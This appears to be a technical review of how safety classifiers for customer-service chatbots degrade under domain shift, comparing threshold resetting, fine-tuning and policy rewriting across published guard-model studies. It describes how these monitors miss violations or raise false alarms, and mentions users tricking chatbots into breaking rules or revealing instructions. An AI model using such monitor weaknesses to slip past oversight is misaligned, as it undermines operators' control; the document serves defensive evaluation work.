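# Domain shift in safety classifiers trained on synthetic customer-service dialogues, and when fine-tuning is needed

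## What these classifiers do and what can change between training and use

A safety classifier is a model that reads a chatbot's input, its output or a whole conversation and scores whether the text breaks a rule. Companies with customer-service chatbots use these classifiers to catch, for example, a customer trying to make the bot reveal its instructions or a bank's bot recommending shares. Many sources call them guardrails or guard models. The policy is the written rule or set of rules that defines what the classifier must flag.

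An operator usually wants the classifier in place on launch day, before the chatbot has had any customers, so many operators train it on synthetic dialogues. These are conversations that a language model wrote wholly or partly, or that a simulated user held with a chatbot. After launch, the classifier is applied to messages from real customers, and the operator may later reuse it for another business or in another language. The source domain is the setting that supplied the training data, and the target domain is the setting where the classifier is used. Domain shift is any difference between the two that can change the classifier's error rates. Some shifts call for fine-tuning, which means training the model's weights further on labelled examples of the task. Others have cheaper fixes, so the operator has to work out what has changed before paying for labels.

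### Where a classifier sits and what form it takes

A classifier that checks the customer's message can stop a request before the chatbot acts on it. One that checks the reply catches the chatbot's own errors, such as a false statement that it has cancelled an order, which no check on the customer's message could reveal. Some violations can be detected only from the conversation as a whole. For example, whether "yes, go ahead" is harmless depends on what the chatbot has just offered. *Persona Guardrail* (Pal, Maddireddy and colleagues, 2026) describes how Uber checks both the requests to its customer-facing agents and the agents' replies. These agents are chatbots that can also take actions such as making bookings. The customer waits while both checks run, so Uber wanted each verdict in under a tenth of a second.

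A guard model's accuracy on one part of a conversation is a poor predictor of its accuracy on another. In *TRACE*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested 18 guard models on users' prompts, on the reasoning four language models produced in response, and on the final replies. Fourteen of the 18 scored best on the prompts. The F1 score (a combined measure explained below) of WildGuard, a model with 7 billion parameters, dropped from 86.4% on prompts to 69.9% on replies. Most of the labels came from a majority vote of three language models, so unclear labels on the replies may explain some of that drop.

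The smallest classifiers in use are fine-tuned models with tens or hundreds of millions of parameters. The operator collects texts labelled as violating or harmless, and training adjusts the weights until the model's scores separate the two groups. The model is never given the policy, as OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) explains, so it has to learn the rule from what the labelled examples have in common. If the rule changes, the operator needs new labels and has to retrain the model, but the model is fast and costs little to run.

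A general guard model is larger, and its developer has already trained it for safety classification. Meta's Llama Guard and Google's ShieldGemma come with fixed categories of harm. OpenAI's *User guide for gpt-oss-safeguard* contrasts them with gpt-oss-safeguard, which takes a policy written by the operator and the text to judge, then returns a verdict with its reasoning. OpenAI runs small, fast classifiers before the slower version it uses internally, to select the content that version should assess. It acknowledges that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of labelled examples can still be more accurate.

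A prompted model is a general language model that gets the policy in its prompt and has had no training on the task. Uber chose this form after comparing it with three others. Pal and colleagues report that a fine-tuned classifier did well on the agents in its training data but got worse on new agents and whenever the scope of an agent's job changed. Their comparison uses grades such as "medium" and "high" instead of error rates, but they do give figures for prompted models of different sizes. A model with 3 billion parameters approved only 49% to 67% of legitimate requests, while one with 30 billion, of which about 3 billion are active at a time, approved 99% to 100% and took a median of 95 milliseconds.

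Salesforce, which sells customer-service software, took the opposite approach. Its *SFR-Guard* describes a first generation of fine-tuned classifiers built on BERT and similar small models, then a second built on Phi-3-mini, a small generative language model. Prompting Phi-3-mini without further training gave unsatisfactory results on the company's specialised data. Fine-tuning improved them significantly, though the company publishes no figures for the difference. The two accounts are consistent if only small models need fine-tuning.

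### Why operators train on synthetic dialogues

The simplest reason to train on synthetic dialogues is that there are no user logs before launch. In *A Flexible Large Language Models Guardrail Development Methodology*, Chua, Chan and Khoo (2024) worked for the Singapore government's technology agency on detecting off-topic requests. They started from a written description of the problem, then had GPT-4o invent chatbots with their own instructions, and on-topic and off-topic messages for each one. This produced more than 2 million labelled pairs without any real users.

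Once logs exist, they contain few violations because most live messages break no rule, as Cheng, Gentile and colleagues (2025) note in *Backprompting*, their work on an IBM detector of health advice. In *Fence*, Lakara, Shi and Silavong (2026) built filters for two JPMorgan applications. They could sample hundreds of harmless queries from the bank's logs, but they had to use a language model to write the unsafe ones because real examples were scarce and annotation was expensive. When the harmless examples are real and the unsafe ones are synthetic, a classifier can learn to tell human from machine writing and only appear to have learned the policy.

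Privacy concerns rule out much of the remaining real data. According to *DiRAFT* (2026), which proposes synthetic transcripts as a substitute, financial conversations can reveal a customer's holdings, planned transactions and debts even after names are masked. The customer calls to insurers in the *DialogPII* dataset (2026) are also synthetic. Gemini generated them because real calls are usually subject to ethical, legal and institutional restrictions.

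Synthetic text is easy to produce in bulk, but Chua and colleagues warn that the generating model may leave artefacts of style in it and that real usage might differ significantly. Testing the classifier on more text from the same generator is an in-distribution test, meaning that the examples come from the same sources as the training data. Such a test can overstate how well the classifier will perform in use. A held-out-domain test uses a business, dataset or language that was absent from the classifier's training data.

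### Three kinds of shift

The definitions below distinguish the possible changes and follow *Adjusted Count Quantification Learning on Graphs* (2025). In them, *x* is a message, *y* is its correct label, and *p* and *q* are probabilities in the source and target domains, respectively.

**The wording changes.** In covariate shift, the distribution of messages changes, *q(x) ≠ p(x)*, but the correct label for any given message stays the same, *q(y | x) = p(y | x)*. For example, an airline's customers write about rebooking, bags and vouchers, while a bank's customers write about blocked cards and disputed payments. Suppose a classifier trained on airline dialogues has to detect attempts to override the chatbot's instructions. A bank customer who writes "please override the block on my card" is making an ordinary request, but the training data may have contained no harmless message with the word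 "override". The classifier can then mislabel the request, because training fixed its behaviour only for the kind of text in the training data.

**The share of violations changes.** Here *q(y) ≠ p(y)*, but violations and harmless messages each look the same as before, *q(x | y) = p(x | y)*. This is called prior probability shift, or label shift. For example, a retailer's filter may be trained on equal numbers of off-topic and on-topic messages, then deployed where one message in 200 is off-topic. *TWGuard* (2026) found that 7.2% of a set of real Taiwan-specific data was unsafe. A classifier trained at that natural ratio raised fewer false alarms than one trained on balanced data, but had slightly lower recall. The Qwen Team's *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) likewise found that doubling the proportion of safe examples in training made the model more permissive on borderline cases.

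**The labeling rule can change**, so that the same message needs a different label. This is concept shift, *q(y | x) ≠ p(y | x)*. For example, a clinic's chatbot is meant to give medical advice that a shop's chatbot must not give. The IBM detector flags any text that recommends a course of action for someone's health, whether the advice is good or bad. This suits the shop, but at the clinic the detector would flag the advice the chatbot is supposed to give, and those flags would be correct under the definition it was trained on. Pal and colleagues built a test of this by taking 288 requests that were valid for one agent and presenting them to another, such as a flight booking sent to a banking agent.

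Classifiers and datasets that share the label "unsafe" can define it differently. Qwen3Guard has a middle label, "controversial", which an operator can count as unsafe (strict mode) or safe (loose mode). On prompts from Aegis, a public benchmark, the largest version had an F1 of 91.4% in strict mode and 76.0% in loose mode. On OpenAI's moderation dataset, loose mode scored higher, with 81.3% against 68.8% for strict mode. Much of what looks like poor transfer between public datasets could be disagreement about what counts as unsafe.

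Each formal definition assumes that one thing changes while another stays fixed. In practice, moving a classifier from an airline to a bank will often change the wording, the share of unsafe messages and the rule for what counts as unsafe all at once. A single drop in accuracy does not show how much each change contributed.

### How to measure the errors

Most classifiers produce a score, and the operator picks a threshold above which a message counts as flagged. Recall is the share of violations that the classifier flags. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless messages that it flags. Precision is the share of flagged messages that really are violations. Recall and the false-positive rate each look at one group only, so a change in the share of violations leaves both as they were. Precision mixes the groups. With *π* for the share of violations, it follows from the other two by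 a formula that *Reasoning-Enhanced Rare-Event Prediction with Balanced Outcome Correction* (2026) sets out for rare events in general:

precision = (*π* × recall) / (*π* × recall + (1 − *π*) × false-positive rate)

Take a classifier with 90% recall and a 2% false-positive rate, and give it 10,000 messages.

| Setting | Violations | True alarms | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced test | 5,000 | 4,500 | 100 | 98% |
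| Live traffic, 0.5% violations | 50 | 45 | 199 | 18% |
| Live traffic, and new wording raises the false-positive rate to 6% | 50 | 45 | 597 | 7% |

The classifier makes each kind of mistake at the same rate in the first two rows, but in the second row four in five alarms are false because harmless messages outnumber violations by 199 to 1. In the third row the classifier itself also performs worse, with consequences that an operator who had seen only the balanced test would not have expected. Someone reviewing the flagged messages would read about 13 false alarms for each true one, and if the chatbot refuses every flagged message, it would wrongly turn away nearly 600 customers in 10,000.

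AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, does not depend on a threshold. It is the probability that a random violation scores above a random harmless message, so 1.0 is perfect ranking and 0.5 is chance. Because it ignores the threshold, AUROC can fail to reflect the damage in the third row. If every score rises by the same amount, the ranking and AUROC stay the same, but more harmless messages score above the old threshold. *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (Shire and Kim, 2026) reports a similar case. Its classifiers used the internal activations of a language model as input, and the shift came from updating that model while keeping the prompts the same. In the worst of 18 comparisons, the false-positive rate rose from 1.01% to 15.12%, while AUROC changed by at most 0.0058 in any of them.

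F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), and is high only if both are. Macro F1 is the average of the F1 scores for the violating and harmless classes. It reveals when a classifier has learned nothing, even if its accuracy looks respectable. Lakara and colleagues tested an off-topic filter on 154 safe and 46 unsafe queries. Before any training on the task, the small model Gemma-3-1B had an accuracy of 0.77 but a macro F1 of 0.44. A program that always answers "safe" would get the same two scores, because it would be right on 154 of 200 queries, with an F1 of 0.87 on the safe class and zero on the unsafe one.

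### Three remedies

**Threshold resetting** means choosing a new cut-off on data from the target domain without changing the model's weights. To restore a false-positive rate, the operator needs only a sample of harmless messages from the new setting, and those are plentiful. Shire and Kim reset their thresholds on stored harmless prompts and brought the average false-positive rate back to between 0.96 and 1.02 times its target. The best cut-off can vary widely between datasets. In *When Benchmarks Lie* (2026), a study of malicious-prompt classifiers, it ranged from 0.01 to 0.73.

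A new cut-off can correct for a change of wording if violations still score above harmless messages, though recall often falls. In the third row of the table, recall stayed at 90% while false alarms tripled, so the scores of harmless messages must have moved closer to those of violations. A cut-off high enough to bring the false-positive rate back to 2% will therefore miss some violations. If recall fell to 70% at that cut-off, precision would recover only to 15%.

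In *Beyond AUROC*, Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026) set thresholds for several detectors of attacks on chatbots, aiming for 5% false positives on 200 prompts from a curated collection. On real users' prompts, one detector had a false positive rate of 11.6% to 27.2%, depending on which of four language models it was attached to. They calculated that chance variation in a sample of 200 would explain rates only up to about 9%. Resetting the threshold on real prompts brought the rate down to between 3.2% and 5.4%. The original threshold had been too low for real traffic, and on one of the models, raising it reduced average detection across twelve families of attack from 96.5% to 57.0%.

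When only the share of violations has changed, the classifier separates violations from other messages as well as before, but the operator wants a different balance of errors. Shire and Kim cite long-standing corrections that adjust a classifier's outputs to a new share. If the training data were balanced and the score is an accurate probability, the correction for 0.5% violations divides the odds by 199. A score of 0.9, or odds of 9 to 1, then becomes a probability of about 4%, and only messages with an original score above 0.995 are more likely than not to be violations. The correction keeps the messages in the same order, so it amounts to moving the cut-off and cannot make the classifier better at telling the two groups apart. For half its alarms to be correct at 90% recall, the classifier in the table would need a false-positive rate of 0.45%, which a new cut-off can achieve only if the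 classifier's ranking already allows it.

**Fine-tuning** on target-domain examples changes the weights and therefore the ranking. Sometimes only this can repair the effects of a change in wording or content, as Zhang, Qiu and colleagues (2026) show in *Unimodal Shortcuts and Joint Scene-Intent Dependence in Vision-Language Safety Representations*. They trained simple classifiers on the internal states of models that read images and text, using one safety benchmark for training and another for testing. With the old threshold, the false-positive rate reached 79.5% against a target of 5%. A new threshold lowered it to between 4.2% and 5.1%, though this was partly guaranteed because they set the threshold and measured the rate on the same examples. But AUROC on the new benchmark was only 0.48 to 0.67, and recall was only 6.4% to 14.4%. Even choosing the best threshold using the test labels gave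 a recall of no more than 14.8%, whereas classifiers trained on the new benchmark reached 34.4% to 88.9%. Zhang and colleagues call the first problem threshold shift and the second ranking collapse. Images differ from customer-service text, but the distinction applies to any classifier that outputs a score.

Fine-tuning can also teach a new rule if someone relabels the examples under it. No threshold can make the shop's detector follow the clinic's rule, because the replies it scores highest there are the ones the clinic wants. Most of the work in labeling is finding violations. If 0.5% of messages are violations, a person who labels 10,000 random messages will find about 50.

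**Rewriting the policy** is an option when the classifier reads a written policy, as prompted models and guard models like gpt-oss-safeguard do. It is the natural fix when a rule changes. For example, a clinic whose bot may give medical advice can delete the ban on it and list what the bot still may not do, such as change a prescribed dose. OpenAI recommends including instructions, definitions, criteria, and a few borderline examples, and says policies of 400 to 600 tokens (a few hundred words) have worked best so far.

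Pal and colleagues measured how much a model improves with a better prompt. With only a general description of each agent, the model classified 85.7% of messages correctly and caught 57.3% of those outside the agent's job. A written list of permitted requests raised the share caught to 83.3%. One rewrite, guided by the errors, raised it to 93.5% and brought overall accuracy to 95.9%. The rate of wrongly blocked messages stayed near 3.7% throughout. The benchmark was mostly synthetic, and its labels came from the same list of permitted requests that was in the prompt, so the gain would probably be smaller with live customers.

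Rewriting the policy can also help with new wording if the policy leaves the new business's vocabulary unclear. It does little when the share of violations changes. Moving the threshold can help with that, but a model that returns only yes or no has no threshold to move. A small fine-tuned classifier has a threshold but no policy text to edit.

To find out which repair a classifier needs, an operator can run it on live traffic without letting it block anything. Uber does this after deployment and calls it shadow mode. A few hundred labelled messages from this traffic give a usable estimate of the false-positive rate. But if 0.5% of messages are violations, a sample of 300 will contain about one or two, which is too few to estimate recall. As long as false alarms stay low, an operator may therefore not notice that the classifier no longer reliably ranks violations above harmless messages.

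## Classifiers for rule violations in customer-service conversations

Many of the rules a business sets for its chatbot concern things that are harmless elsewhere. A restaurant may forbid its bot to mention discounts, and a bus company may forbid guarantees of arrival times. Guard models with fixed categories of harm have no category for such rules, so the business must either train a classifier on them or put them in a model's prompt. Either way, customers will soon have conversations that nobody anticipated, and the business will change its rules.

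### New ways of breaking a known rule

In *CONSCENDI*, Sun, Nair and colleagues (2024) kept the rules fixed and varied only how the chatbot broke them. They built classifiers for three virtual assistants that helped users with restaurants, buses and flights, each with seven or eight rules. The work dates from 2023. GPT-4 wrote most of the training data, and several GPT-3 models served as the classifiers. The classifier read the last two exchanges of a conversation and returned the number of the broken rule, or "none".

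To make the data, GPT-3.5 Turbo first wrote ten one-sentence scenarios per rule, describing how an assistant might break it. For the ban on discussing promotions, one scenario was a user asking for coupons for a particular restaurant. Sun and colleagues edited the scenarios by hand. GPT-4 then wrote conversations in which the assistant broke the rule as the scenario described. It made a compliant version of each conversation by replacing only the assistant's final message, and also wrote ordinary conversations with no violation. The 4,671 examples cost $58.93 to generate. Human raters checked 453 of the test labels and agreed with about 90% of them.

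The twins are meant to stop a classifier from relying on topic words. If coupons came up only in violations, a classifier could learn to flag the word "coupon" and ignore the assistant's reply. A twin contains the same question about coupons but no violation, so the classifier has to use the reply to tell the two apart.

For the main test, Sun and colleagues left three of the ten scenarios out of training. The table shows accuracy on those three. An answer counted as correct only if it named the right rule. Davinci was the largest GPT-3 model.

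| Model | Restaurants | Buses | Flights |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, prompted with the rules and five examples | 58.1% | 84.7% | 77.8% |
| Davinci, trained with scenarios but no twins | 65.8% | 63.5% | 57.3% |
| Davinci, trained with twins but no scenarios | 83.6% | 85.5% | 76.8% |
| Davinci, trained with both | 94.3% | 96.1% | 93.4% |

The smallest GPT-3 model did nearly as well with the full training data, at 89.4% to 94.1%. These models beat GPT-4, even though GPT-4 wrote the conversations. GPT-4 classified 99.3% of the ordinary conversations correctly but only 63.6% of the twins, compared with 96.6% for davinci. In one error, GPT-4 flagged an assistant's refusal to recommend a restaurant that serves alcohol to minors under a rule against discussing or promoting illegal activities. In another, it treated a scheduled bus time as a guarantee, although the assistant had warned that the time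 might change.

The first of those verdicts is defensible, since a refusal in a sense "discusses" underage drinking. The fine-tuned models had learned what Sun and colleagues counted as a violation by training on hundreds of twins labelled harmless, while GPT-4 had a generic prompt and five examples. Stating in the prompt that refusals are allowed might have closed much of the gap, as a more detailed prompt did in Uber's tests.

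Davinci's accuracy averaged about 97.5% on the scenarios from its training data and 94.5% on the new ones. This 3-point drop probably comes from the different mix of conversations in the two tests rather than from the unfamiliar scenarios, since GPT-4, which had no such training, also dropped by 5 to 21 points. Over 70% of the conversations in the first test broke no rule, and many of these were ordinary ones that are easy to classify. The second test has almost exactly as many harmless conversations as violations, which suggests that the harmless ones are all twins. If davinci's accuracy on each type of conversation had stayed the same, the change in mix alone would have lowered its average by about 2.5 points.

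The amount of training data mattered more than the novelty of the scenarios. With roughly one training conversation for each rule and scenario, a mid-sized GPT-3 model scored 47% to 50% on the new scenarios, no better than a program that always answers "none". With two conversations, it passed 90% for the restaurant and flight assistants but stayed at 48% for the bus assistant. It passed 92% for all three assistants only with the full three or four conversations.

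Fine-tuning on the same data did not help Llama 2 70B. It scored 56.6% to 65.1% on the new scenarios, compared with 62.4% to 74.5% with prompting alone. It often wrote an explanation instead of the rule number the task called for, so the training run may have failed.

Sun and colleagues therefore have good evidence that a small classifier can handle new violations of a rule it was trained on. But the shift in their test is mild, because the assistants, the rules and the model that wrote the conversations stayed the same.

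### Rules that never appeared in training

Hoover, Baherwani and colleagues (2025, *DynaGuard*) wanted to avoid retraining a classifier for every new rule, so they trained a model, also called DynaGuard, to apply whatever policy its prompt contains. They built the DynaBench dataset for it.

They began with about 500 handwritten rules covering matters such as returns, tone, privacy law and when to hand a customer to the sales team. They used GPT-4o, Gemini and Claude to expand these into a bank of 5,000. They then created 40,000 policies by combining rules from the bank, usually a few per policy, and having a language model paraphrase them to avoid duplicates. Smaller GPT models wrote conversations for these policies, using invented profiles of the company and the customer. In some conversations, the customer tries to trick the chatbot into breaking a rule.

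GPT-4o labelled each conversation against one rule at a time. DynaGuard had the harder task of judging whether the chatbot had broken any part of a long policy. Three people reviewed 743 of the more difficult training examples and agreed with 92.6% of the labels.

The test set has 543 conversations, and none of its rules appear in the training set, which is why *UniGuard* (2026) also uses it to test a guard model on unseen policies. People wrote a description of each test conversation, and language models helped turn the descriptions into dialogue. The median policy has ten rules. In one example, a gym's chatbot must not reveal members' appointment times. A user asks it for slots before noon if a certain member has a session on August 15, and for slots after noon otherwise. The chatbot offers 9 and 10 a.m., which reveals that the member has a session that day without mentioning it. In another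 example, the policy bans talk of shell companies as tax havens. The chatbot recommends a Cayman Islands firm that sells seashells, which the policy allows.

Guard models with fixed categories did badly on DynaBench even when Hoover and colleagues put the policy in their prompts. Llama Guard 3 had an F1 of 13.1% and WildGuard 20.9%. The 8-billion-parameter DynaGuard reached 73.1%, just ahead of GPT-4o-mini at 70.1%. Most of DynaGuard's lead over other guard models comes from its training data. Before fine-tuning, the general model Qwen3-4B had an F1 of 26.7% on DynaBench. Training on four public datasets of harmful content raised this only to 33.3%, while training on the synthetic policies raised it to 75.4%. Training on the policies alone also raised its F1 on WildGuard's test of harmful content from 41.0% to 68.0%, though training on the harm data raised it more, to 79.6%. Fine-tuning on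 thousands of different rules evidently taught the model something about applying rules in general that fine-tuning on a fixed list of harms did not.

How well DynaGuard-8B applies a new rule depends heavily on the kind of rule. It got 1.4% of conversations wrong in tests of industry-specific policies, so the vocabulary of an unfamiliar industry seems to have caused little trouble. The error rate was 53.4% for rules that require counting, 60.7% for rules with several clauses and 73.4% for rules that depend on factual knowledge. Each category has only about 34 conversations on average, but differences this large are unlikely to be chance. A rule that requires counting, such as "connect the customer to a person after the fourth request, but not before", would deserve its own test in any business.

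*SafePyramid* (2026) objects that DynaBench mostly tests whether a chatbot followed explicit instructions, such as a ban on emojis, and has little to do with applying safety rules. This objection is weaker for customer service, where many of the operator's rules are explicit instructions like this.

The false-positive rate is a bigger worry. Hoover and colleagues also tested DynaGuard-8B on IFEval, a benchmark of instructions such as formatting requirements. It caught 157 of 232 violations (68%) and wrongly flagged 43 of 309 correct answers (14%). If a classifier with these error rates ran on traffic with 0.5% violations, only about one in 42 flags would be correct.

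In *AdaGuard*, Feng, Ding and colleagues (2026) retested DynaGuard-8B on DynaBench and on their own dataset, AdaptiveSafety, which pairs records of AI agents using tools with policies of 1 to 100 rules. They compared DynaGuard-8B with a prompted GPT-5.2 and with AdaGuard-8B, which they had trained on AdaptiveSafety. The false-positive rates below are calculated from their published precision and recall.

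| Model | DynaBench: recall | DynaBench: false positives | AdaptiveSafety: recall | AdaptiveSafety: false positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DynaGuard-8B | 69% | 9% | 73% | 45% |
| AdaGuard-8B | 75% | 21% | 82% | 3% |
| GPT-5.2, prompted | 75% | 9% | 94% | 42% |

Each fine-tuned model raises far fewer false alarms on the benchmark that its own developers built. Overfitting to the training data may explain part of this difference. However, GPT-5.2 was not trained on either benchmark, and its false-positive rate rose almost as much on AdaptiveSafety as DynaGuard's did. AdaptiveSafety must therefore differ from DynaBench in a way that also affects untrained models. One possible difference is AdaptiveSafety's labeling convention, under which a malicious request in the record does not count as a violation unless the agent itself does something wrong. AdaGuard had thousands of examples from which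 to learn that convention.

A model that applies the policy it is given should also stop flagging a conversation once the relevant rule is removed. Li, Zhao and Xiao (2026), in *LPG*, tested this by deleting only the broken rule from each policy, which made "safe" the correct answer. DynaGuard-8B switched to "safe" in only 36% of cases. Qwen3-4B, a general model not trained as a guard, switched in 64%, or 82% when it reasoned step by step first. Qwen3-4B answers "safe" too often in general, which may inflate its score but does not explain DynaGuard's low one. *LPG* also reports that changing the order of the rules, which should make no difference, lowered DynaGuard's accuracy on another benchmark, GuardSet-X, from 81.7% to 74.2%.

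The deletion test resembles what happens when an operator moves a classifier to a business with looser rules. If DynaGuard has learned that certain content is usually forbidden, it may keep flagging that content for a client who allows it. Li and colleagues had an interest in finding this weakness because they were proposing a rival model. They trained their model on rule lists that constantly changed in order and combination, but it scored 72.2% on a version of DynaBench with shuffled and deleted rules, hardly better than DynaGuard-8B's 71.8%, so varying the rule lists in training has not solved the problem on this benchmark.

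### Synthetic training and human-labelled tests

CONSCENDI and DynaBench do not establish whether a classifier that does well on synthetic conversations will do as well on other material. *BARRED*, by Mazza and Levi (2026) of the vendor Plurai, comes closer to answering this because it reports scores for the same classifiers on a synthetic and a human-labelled test set for each of four tasks.

The method starts from a single written rule and 10 to 30 unlabelled examples. GPT-5-mini first identifies the dimensions along which cases can differ. For a rule that forbids a chatbot to disclose the GPS coordinates of individual employees, one dimension is what the coordinates refer to. GPT-5-mini then lists possible values for each dimension and estimates how likely each one is. Asking for a whole distribution produces unusual values that a model would rarely generate if asked for one example at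 a time.

The program then picks a dimension, a value and a label at random, and prompts GPT-5-mini to write a borderline case that fits them and would be hard for a good classifier to label. GPT-5-mini also gives the reasoning for the label.

Three copies of GPT-5-mini debate whether the label is right. One is an advocate that always defends the label. The other two are judges, one inclined to flag doubtful cases and one strict. They have up to two rounds to consider the case and the other agents' arguments, and the case passes only if both judges agree with the intended label. If it fails, the generator receives the judges' objections, rewrites the case and submits it again. The program discards the case after a fixed number of failures.

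For the GPS rule, for example, the generator had to write a permitted conversation in which the coordinates were not those of any employee. Instead, it wrote one in which a repair company's chatbot gives the exact positions of three named technicians. Both judges rejected it, and in the rewrite the chatbot gives the coordinates of service centres. Without the debate, the classifier would have trained on a clear violation labelled as harmless. Mazza and Levi found that training on unchecked cases gave an accuracy of 0.58 on human-labelled data, compared with 0.85 with the debate. When a single model criticised and revised its own cases, accuracy was 0.53.

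They generated 1,000 examples for each of four tasks and fine-tuned several models on them. Two of the tasks use rules from DynaBench. One rule bans disclosing employees' coordinates, and the other requires the chatbot to give a set response when a user repeats the same message three times. The third task is to check whether an AI agent's written plan follows its instructions, and the fourth is to detect health advice. The table gives accuracy for Qwen2.5 14B before and after fine-tuning, and for two prompted models.

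| Task | Test set | Items | Qwen 14B, untuned | Qwen 14B, fine-tuned | GPT-4.1, prompted | GPT-5-mini, prompted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repetition | Human | 158 | 0.48 | 0.93 | 0.90 | 0.94 |
| Repetition | Synthetic | 114 | 0.54 | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Privacy | Human | 112 | 0.53 | 0.85 | 0.82 | 0.87 |
| Privacy | Synthetic | 117 | 0.59 | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.98 |
| Agent's plan | Human | 164 | 0.50 | 0.92 | 0.80 | 0.92 |
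| Agent's plan | Synthetic | 124 | 0.40 | 0.98 | 0.58 | 0.93 |
| Health advice | Human | 200 | 0.60 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.73 |
| Health advice | Synthetic | 123 | 0.72 | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.94 |

Fine-tuning on synthetic data raised Qwen's scores on the human sets from 0.53 to 0.85 for privacy and from 0.60 to 0.85 for health advice. On the synthetic sets, the fine-tuned model scored 0.97 for privacy and 0.98 for health advice. An operator who had run only the synthetic privacy test would have expected 3 errors in 100, but the model made 15 in 100 on the human set.

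Most of Qwen's drop from the synthetic to the human test sets, and possibly all of it, must come from the test sets themselves rather than from its training on synthetic text. All seven models that Mazza and Levi tested without fine-tuning also did worse on the human sets for both tasks. GPT-4.1, used only with a prompt, fell from 0.97 to 0.82 on privacy and from 0.97 to 0.85 on health advice. These drops of 15 and 12 points are about the same as Qwen's 12 and 13.

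The synthetic tests may be easier because of how Mazza and Levi built them. They used a procedure similar to the one for the training data and then had a person verify every item. If that procedure included the debate, it would have removed the cases on which the judges could not agree, which are likely to be difficult for any model. For health advice, the definitions may also differ. The human set comes from an existing public dataset with its own definition of advice, whereas the synthetic labels follow the rule as GPT-5-mini's judges interpreted it. In one debate, the judges at first disagreed about whether an explanation of how an ingredient in flu vaccines works was health advice. If such cases are labeled differently in the two sets, that is a concept shift, and more realistic wording in the training data would not fix it.

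The results on the agent's plan task give more reason to suspect that synthetic training has a drawback. The fine-tuned Qwen led GPT-4.1 by 40 points on the synthetic set but by only 12 on the human one, and its lead over GPT-5-mini shrank from 5 points to nothing. Some of what it learned apparently applied only to synthetic plans, although it still improved from 0.50 to 0.92 on the human set. On the repetition task, it did slightly better on the human set than on the synthetic one.

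Testing on the "human" data is also not equivalent to testing on messages from real customers. DynaBench supplied only 34 test conversations for the repetition rule and 22 for the privacy rule, and language models had helped write those. Mazza and Levi added the rest and describe them as human-annotated, which leaves open who or what wrote them. For the agent's plan task, a person introduced faults into plans that had none.

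The human sets are too small to rank the better models. With 112 items, the 95% margin of error around an accuracy of 0.85 is nearly 7 points either way. The improvement from 0.53 is far larger, but the difference between the fine-tuned Qwen and GPT-5-mini on privacy is only about two conversations. GPT-5-mini matched or beat Qwen on three of the four human sets with only a prompt, and Qwen was clearly ahead only on health advice. Another fine-tuned model, GPT-4.1-nano, did a little better than Qwen and scored 0.87 to 0.96 on the human sets, matching or beating every prompted model. In this experiment, the benefits of fine-tuning are mostly lower cost and higher speed, since it makes a small model as accurate as a larger one that reasons before it answers.

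Each of these classifiers also handles only one rule, while the median policy in DynaBench's test set has ten. An operator could run ten classifiers, but their false alarms would add up. If each one wrongly flagged 2% of harmless conversations and their mistakes were independent, together they would flag about 18%. Mazza and Levi report only accuracy, so the false-alarm rate of each classifier can't be determined from their results.

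### A vendor's account of a working system

Ada, which sells customer-service agents to other businesses, has used a classifier of this general kind. *Case Study* (Webb, 2026) describes the project for Oumi, which supplied the training platform, so this is a vendor's report of its own success. Before its agent takes an action, Ada checks the action against the client's standard operating procedure, which sets out how the agent must handle each type of request. Ada had been using GPT-4.1 Mini for this check, but the model, though 87.5% accurate, was too slow for live conversations.

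Because Ada had only about 20 labelled examples, the team generated 250 synthetic operating procedures for industries such as finance, travel and online retail, then thousands of conversations in which the agent either followed the procedure or broke it. They varied the length of the conversations and how clearly the customers expressed themselves. Like DynaGuard, the classifier takes the policy as input along with the conversation, so in principle it can be used for a new client without retraining. It is a fine-tuned Qwen3 with 4 billion parameters, and according to Webb it beat GPT-4.1 Mini by 4% in accuracy with half as many false positives.

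Webb does not say what the test set contained, whether any of its conversations came from real customers, or whether the operating procedures in it were absent from the training data. A 4% lead would be about one conversation if the team tested on the 20 or so labelled examples. If they tested on synthetic conversations from the same pipeline, the test was only in-distribution.

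## Off-topic and prompt-injection filters tested on real queries

Developers have tested rule-violation classifiers mostly on conversations that a language model wrote or helped write. They have tested off-topic and prompt-injection filters on more human-written text. An off-topic filter flags requests outside the chatbot's job, such as asking a bank's chatbot for a recipe. A prompt-injection filter flags messages that try to override the chatbot's instructions. Operators often train both on synthetic examples, and the results on human text range from good to no better than labeling every message safe.

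### Distractors written by people

*CantTalkAboutThis* (Sreedhar, Rebedea et al., 2024) trained chatbots to stay on topic with synthetic dialogues from nine domains, including banking, insurance, travel and health. GPT-4 Turbo wrote 60 scenarios per domain, such as booking a flight, and detailed chatbot instructions for each. A language model then wrote two conversations per scenario that followed these instructions, 1,080 in all. It also wrote five distractors for each conversation, which are user messages meant to draw the chatbot off topic, and chose where to insert them. In one conversation, the user asks how to get a pilot's license after the chatbot confirms a flight booking. The correct reply to a distractor is a fixed refusal.

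Sreedhar and colleagues generated one version of the conversations and distractors with GPT-4 Turbo and another with Mixtral, an open model. They fine-tuned a 43-billion-parameter NVIDIA model on each version, leaving banking out of the training data so that they could test on it. Because they suspected that the synthetic distractors were too easy, they also asked two experts in dialogue systems to write five new distractors for each of 20 banking conversations. The rest of each conversation remained synthetic. In the table, recall is the share of distractors that the chatbot refused to engage with.

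| Model | Recall, GPT-4 Turbo's distractors | Recall, experts' distractors | On-topic messages refused, experts' test |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo, prompted | 74.0% | 52.5% | 0.3% |
| Mixtral, prompted | 47.3% | 5.0% | 0.0% |
| NVIDIA 43B, before this training | 22.9% | 10.1% | 0.9% |
| NVIDIA 43B, trained on GPT-4 Turbo's version | 99.2% | 74.7% | 0.5% |
| NVIDIA 43B, trained on Mixtral's version | 99.8% | 94.9% | 3.3% |

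Both tests used banking, a business the fine-tuned models had not seen in training, and their recall on the synthetic distractors was still above 99%, so the new domain had almost no effect. Recall fell when experts wrote the distractors, and the model trained on GPT-4 Turbo's version missed 25% of them. That model's recall was 24 points lower than on the synthetic test, but GPT-4 Turbo, which had no training on the dialogues, also dropped 21 points. As with the human test sets in Mazza and Levi's BARRED experiment, most of the drop probably comes from harder test items.

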